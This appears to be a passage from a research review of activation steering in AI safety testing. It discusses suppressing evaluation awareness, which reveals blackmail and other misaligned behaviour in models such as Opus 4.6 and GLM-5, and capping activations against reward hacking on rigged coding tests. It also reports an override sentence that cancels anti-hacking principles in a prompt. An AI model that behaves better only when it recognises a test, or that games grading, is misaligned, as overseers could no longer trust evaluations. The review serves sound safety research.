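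This sensitivity is compatible with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing a whole description barely affects its reconstruction. A shift too small to matter for either the original or the edited reconstruction can still be a large part of the difference between them.

A network can learn to produce steering vectors from written instructions without first describing an activation in words. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained one that steered about as well as prompting. It outperformed other activation steering methods, even on instructions absent from its training. But the network received internal information from the model it was steering, so the result doesn't show whether text alone would be enough for VERS.

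Vitenko leaves to future work a comparison with a direction made from two hand-written texts, one predicting a check and the other predicting the next step. If that direction did worse than N, a follow-up experiment would use descriptions of unrelated activations to separate the benefit of the verbalizer's style from the benefit of describing the right activation.

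## Internal edits in safety tests and against reward hacking

Vitenko could judge each edit by counting tokens and checking the answers. Safety testers can't check an edit this way, because they don't already know how the model would act if it mistook a test for real use. If they draw the wrong conclusion from an edit, a developer may release a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

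### Steering evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model look safer than it is. According to *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the testing organisation Apollo could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6's low deception rates came partly from this awareness. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no written signs of awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed.

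Testers therefore try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether the model behaves worse. They run the model on two matched prompts, one of which says the model is being tested, and use the difference between the activations as a steering vector. Adding the vector steers the model toward evaluation awareness, and subtracting it steers the model away. They then measure how often the model shows signs of awareness, how often it misbehaves, or both.

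Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured only the signs of awareness. They took vectors from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 and added them at every layer, usually at a strength of 0.1, meaning a tenth of the average length of an activation in the middle layer. These additions accumulate in the residual stream, so in a model with 50 layers, vectors that all pointed the same way would add up to five times that average length.

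For each transcript, they had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the whole transcript as aware if a grader found evaluation awareness in even one description. This rule magnifies rare mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 description in 1,000 would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware, and one that wrongly flagged 1 in 100 would mark about 40%. But only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

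In all six evaluations that used steering in both directions, the measure rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering. Nine alignment evaluations used negative steering only. In six of these, the model showed almost no awareness before steering. In the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both the NLA measure and the model's written suspicions.

The rise under positive steering is weak evidence that the model's beliefs changed, because the verbalizer may only be describing the vector that the researchers added. The fall in written suspicions is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, which involves no vector. The NLA measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several differences were within the noise. None of these results shows whether Opus 4.6 behaves worse when it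 is less aware of a test.

### What happens to behaviour

Developers report some tests of behaviour in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SAE features and with contrasts such as a fictional versus a real scenario. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that this reduced the model's written awareness of being tested and sometimes increased misaligned responses. In one result reported by *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, the misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case* reports that suppressing this awareness in Opus 4.6 also increased misaligned behaviour, most of all cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts.

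*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists internal signs of evaluation awareness without written ones in 6.5% of turns, written signs alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear. Leaving those aside, testers who read only the output would have missed about 86% of the turns with signs of awareness.

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open reasoning models toward and away from test awareness and found that the effect on safety differed between models.

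The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a more basic problem when it repeated Anthropic's method on the open model GLM-5, using a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone. As a control, the team built a vector from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (Smith), an AI-generated news summary, reports that this vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as an evaluation-awareness vector did. Steering toward "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail. Steering toward "top shelf" often made the model write that it was in a test, and it did not blackmail anyone.

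The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of tests. But their result shows that a tester needs many control vectors, made from ordinary text in the same way as the evaluation vector. A 30-point rise in the blackmail rate from the evaluation vector means little if unrelated vectors often shift the rate by 25 to 35 points. If the evaluation vector were no different from 19 unrelated ones, the chance of it having the largest effect would be 1 in 20.

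### A belief, a related trait or a disturbance

A steering vector can also affect behavior that its label doesn't mention. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* built a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, a script would check the answer to one prompt and a human would check the answer to the other. Steering toward the script made the model more willing to kill in a fictional scenario and less agreeable in its answers to personality questions.

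A commenter pointed out that the prompts varied both the grader and the criterion. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the human judged its overall quality. The commenter computed a separate direction for each difference and removed from each the part that overlapped with the other. The table shows results at a strength of 0.3. "Toward" means toward the script or toward exact correctness.

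| Vector | Lethal action: away | Toward | Reward-hacking gap: away | Toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 84% | 5 | 32 |
| Script or human only | 32% | 74% | 8 | 30 |
| Correctness or quality only | 22% | 92% | 11 | 16 |
| Random, same length | 54% | 36% | 17 | 14 |

The reward-hacking gap depends mainly on who grades the answer, but either difference is enough to change the rate of lethal action. The random vector also had large effects. In a scenario where the model could leak company secrets, it did so 94% of the time with the random vector subtracted and 48% with it added.

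Mood is another possible confounder. *Section 4b*, which summarises part of the Mythos Preview card, reports that vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration or a cautious personality had the opposite effect. If a vector for "this is not a test" also made a model more relaxed, the model could behave worse even if its beliefs about being tested had no influence.

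When behaviour doesn't change, the edit may have failed to make the intended internal change. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), researchers trained a module to edit a model's activations so that it would behave as if its prompt had been different. The prompts described ethical dilemmas, and the difference was a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. Training the module to reproduce the activations from the other prompt transferred the behaviour less effectively than training it to match the model's output probabilities. An edit can therefore come close to the intended activation without having the intended effect. The model may also recover while the steering is still active, as Llama-3.3-70B sometimes did in McKenzie and colleagues' tests.

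A small test can also miss a real effect. If steering raises the true rate of misbehaviour to 8%, a tester who samples 20 transcripts has a 19% chance of finding none. With 50 transcripts, the chance is under 2%.

Testers can check whether their method works by trying it on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers trained to write Python type hints (notes stating what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering made the model act as if deployed during an evaluation. This shows that the method can work, though awareness that researchers trained into a model may be easier to remove than awareness that arose by itself.

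Each explanation calls for its own control:

| Possible explanation | Control | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| General disturbance | Many vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, with the same length and layers | The evaluation vector has a larger effect than nearly all of them |
| A related trait, such as calm | Remove the trait's direction from the vector, and steer with the trait alone | The effect survives the removal, and the trait alone has little effect |
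| The edit missed | Apply the same method to a model with known test-only behaviour | That model switches to its deployment behaviour |
| The intended belief | Make the prompt more or less like a test, without steering | Behaviour changes in the same direction as under steering |

The last control, rewriting the prompt, can change the task as well as the belief. It is still useful because its weaknesses differ from those of steering. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario, which gives testers some idea of what to rewrite.

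### Capping activations to prevent reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend, for example by writing a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering*, tried to prevent it by steering the model as it worked. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by hacking. An honest model would submit a program that does what the task describes, even though that program fails the tests. They also gave it the original tasks, to check whether steering made it worse at programming.

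To find a direction for hacking, they took passages where the model planned a hack and computed how the activations there differed from those in the rest of the same run. They did the same for passages where the model refused to hack, scaled both differences to length 1, and subtracted the refusal difference from the hacking difference. Both kinds of passage tend to come just before the model acts, and the subtraction is meant to remove what they share.

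Let v be this direction, again with length 1, and let p = v · h measure how far an activation h lies along it. Constant steering adds sv to every activation, with the same strength s each time. Activation capping changes only those that exceed a threshold τ, and moves them back exactly to it:

h' = h − max(0, p − τ)v

Here is how the two methods would change three invented values of p:

| p before | After constant steering by −6 | After a cap at −8 |
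|---|---|---|
| −12 | −18 | −12 |
| −3 | −9 | −8 |
| 5 | −1 | −8 |

Constant steering moves the first activation even though it was already far from hacking, and leaves the third above −8. The cap leaves the first unchanged and changes the third the most.

Meek and colleagues also trained vectors directly to make honest statements more likely and hacking statements less likely. For comparison, they put a list of principles against reward hacking in the prompt instead of steering. The table shows some of their results.

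| Method | Hacked the wrong tests | Submitted honestly | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Constant steering by −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Trained vector, constant, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Trained vector, cap at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Principles in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

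Every method in the table reduced hacking, but each percentage comes from 60 runs, which is too few to rank the better methods. For example, a 75% solve rate on the original tasks has a 90% interval of 65% to 83%. The unsteered model's 27% hacking rate isn't typical of the model, because a third of the test tasks were ones it had hacked before.

Preventing a hack also didn't always produce an honest submission. Under constant steering by −6, 22% of runs ended with neither a hack nor an honest submission, compared with 13% without steering.

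To compare how far the methods move activations from their usual range, Meek and colleagues used the Mahalanobis length of each change δ:

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of unsteered activations. The formula gives a step a greater length if activations normally vary little in that direction. A step of 6 along a single direction has a length of 2 if activations normally have a spread of 3 there, given their values in all other directions, and a length of 12 if the spread is 0.5. The researchers averaged this length over all reasoning tokens, counting tokens below the cap as zero, and report that capping disturbs activations less than constant steering does.

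However, a small average change can include a few very large ones. A cap that moves 1 token in 20 by a length of 10 has the same average as constant steering that moves every token by 0.5. Capping and constant steering also had similar results on the original tasks, so the smaller disturbance brought no clear benefit there.

Moving along the direction affects more than hacking, even after the subtraction. Moving away from it also moves the model partly toward finishing its turn, which may explain some of the extra honest submissions. Moving toward it made characters in the model's short stories lie more often. Meek and colleagues did not compare it with random or unrelated directions, so the hack rates alone don't show that the effect is specific to this direction.

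The hacking direction also worked outside programming, but less well. On 309 written requests that invited reward hacking, constant steering with it reduced hacking from 42% to 28%. This took a strength of −24, chosen on separate examples of the same kind. A vector trained for these requests reduced hacking to 6%, but 11% of the answers were degenerate, up from 4%.

Since the prompt worked nearly as well as the best steering, Meek and colleagues tested how easily a user could override it. They added a sentence telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that it should ignore any rule against this. This undid most of the prompt's benefit. They argue that steering should be more robust, but did not try the same sentence on a steered model.

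### Predicting behaviour from activations

Before testers can edit the cause of a behaviour, they need some idea what it is. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether reading a model's activations helps find such causes. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and changed the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

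They turned such experiments into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. A case counted as true if the change shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the shift was at most 15. The false cases were plausible because an investigating model had selected each one for testing.

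In some runs, Opus could also use an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). Its predictions were no better with any of the three than with the transcript alone. The result was the same for both models studied, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Having another model improve the instructions for each tool overnight didn't help either.

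The tools did change some predictions, but the improvements and the mistakes cancelled out. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true cases. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests that activations may carry little information about what a model would do under a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues consider this possible, but also think the information might be there and current tools might fail to extract it.

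They did not allow steering, because an edit could come close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict. Their finding therefore isn't evidence against using edits as tests, but it does suggest that a plausible NLA description is a poor substitute for such a test.

The same kinds of tools have helped audit models that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal or secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an auditing agent with an NLA could identify the root cause of such a model's behaviour without access to its training data. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the tools help because an implanted goal shows up as something unrelated to the prompt, so it stands out. By contrast, the cause of an everyday mistake is usually an ordinary part of the prompt.

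### The evidence each use requires

An edit used only to suggest hypotheses can be wrong fairly often, provided someone tests them by other means, but it should still produce ideas that simpler methods miss. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A fair comparison would give one group of investigators the transcript and another both the transcript and the editing tool, then count the correct causes each group found.

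Testers who use an edit to test a hypothesis should run the controls in the table above and choose the vector, the strength and the expected result beforehand. If suppressing evaluation awareness makes a model blackmail someone, developers have reason to investigate even if the vector worked by inducing calm or by disturbing the model generally, because the model is capable of it. If nothing changes, developers should be reassured only if the same method has worked on a model known to behave a certain way only in tests and they have sampled enough transcripts.

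When an edit serves as an ongoing safeguard, how often it fails matters more than why it works. Developers need to know its failure rate on new tasks, in long conversations and against users who try to defeat it, and how much it worsens the model's performance on ordinary tasks. They also need to repeat these tests whenever they retrain the model, because a direction found in the old model may not work in the new one.

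It takes many runs to show that a failure rate is low. Seeing no hacks in 60 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 4%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, developers would need about 3,000 runs with no hacks. Meek and colleagues' runs took around three hours each on a high-end GPU, so that test would take about 9,000 GPU-hours for one version of one model.
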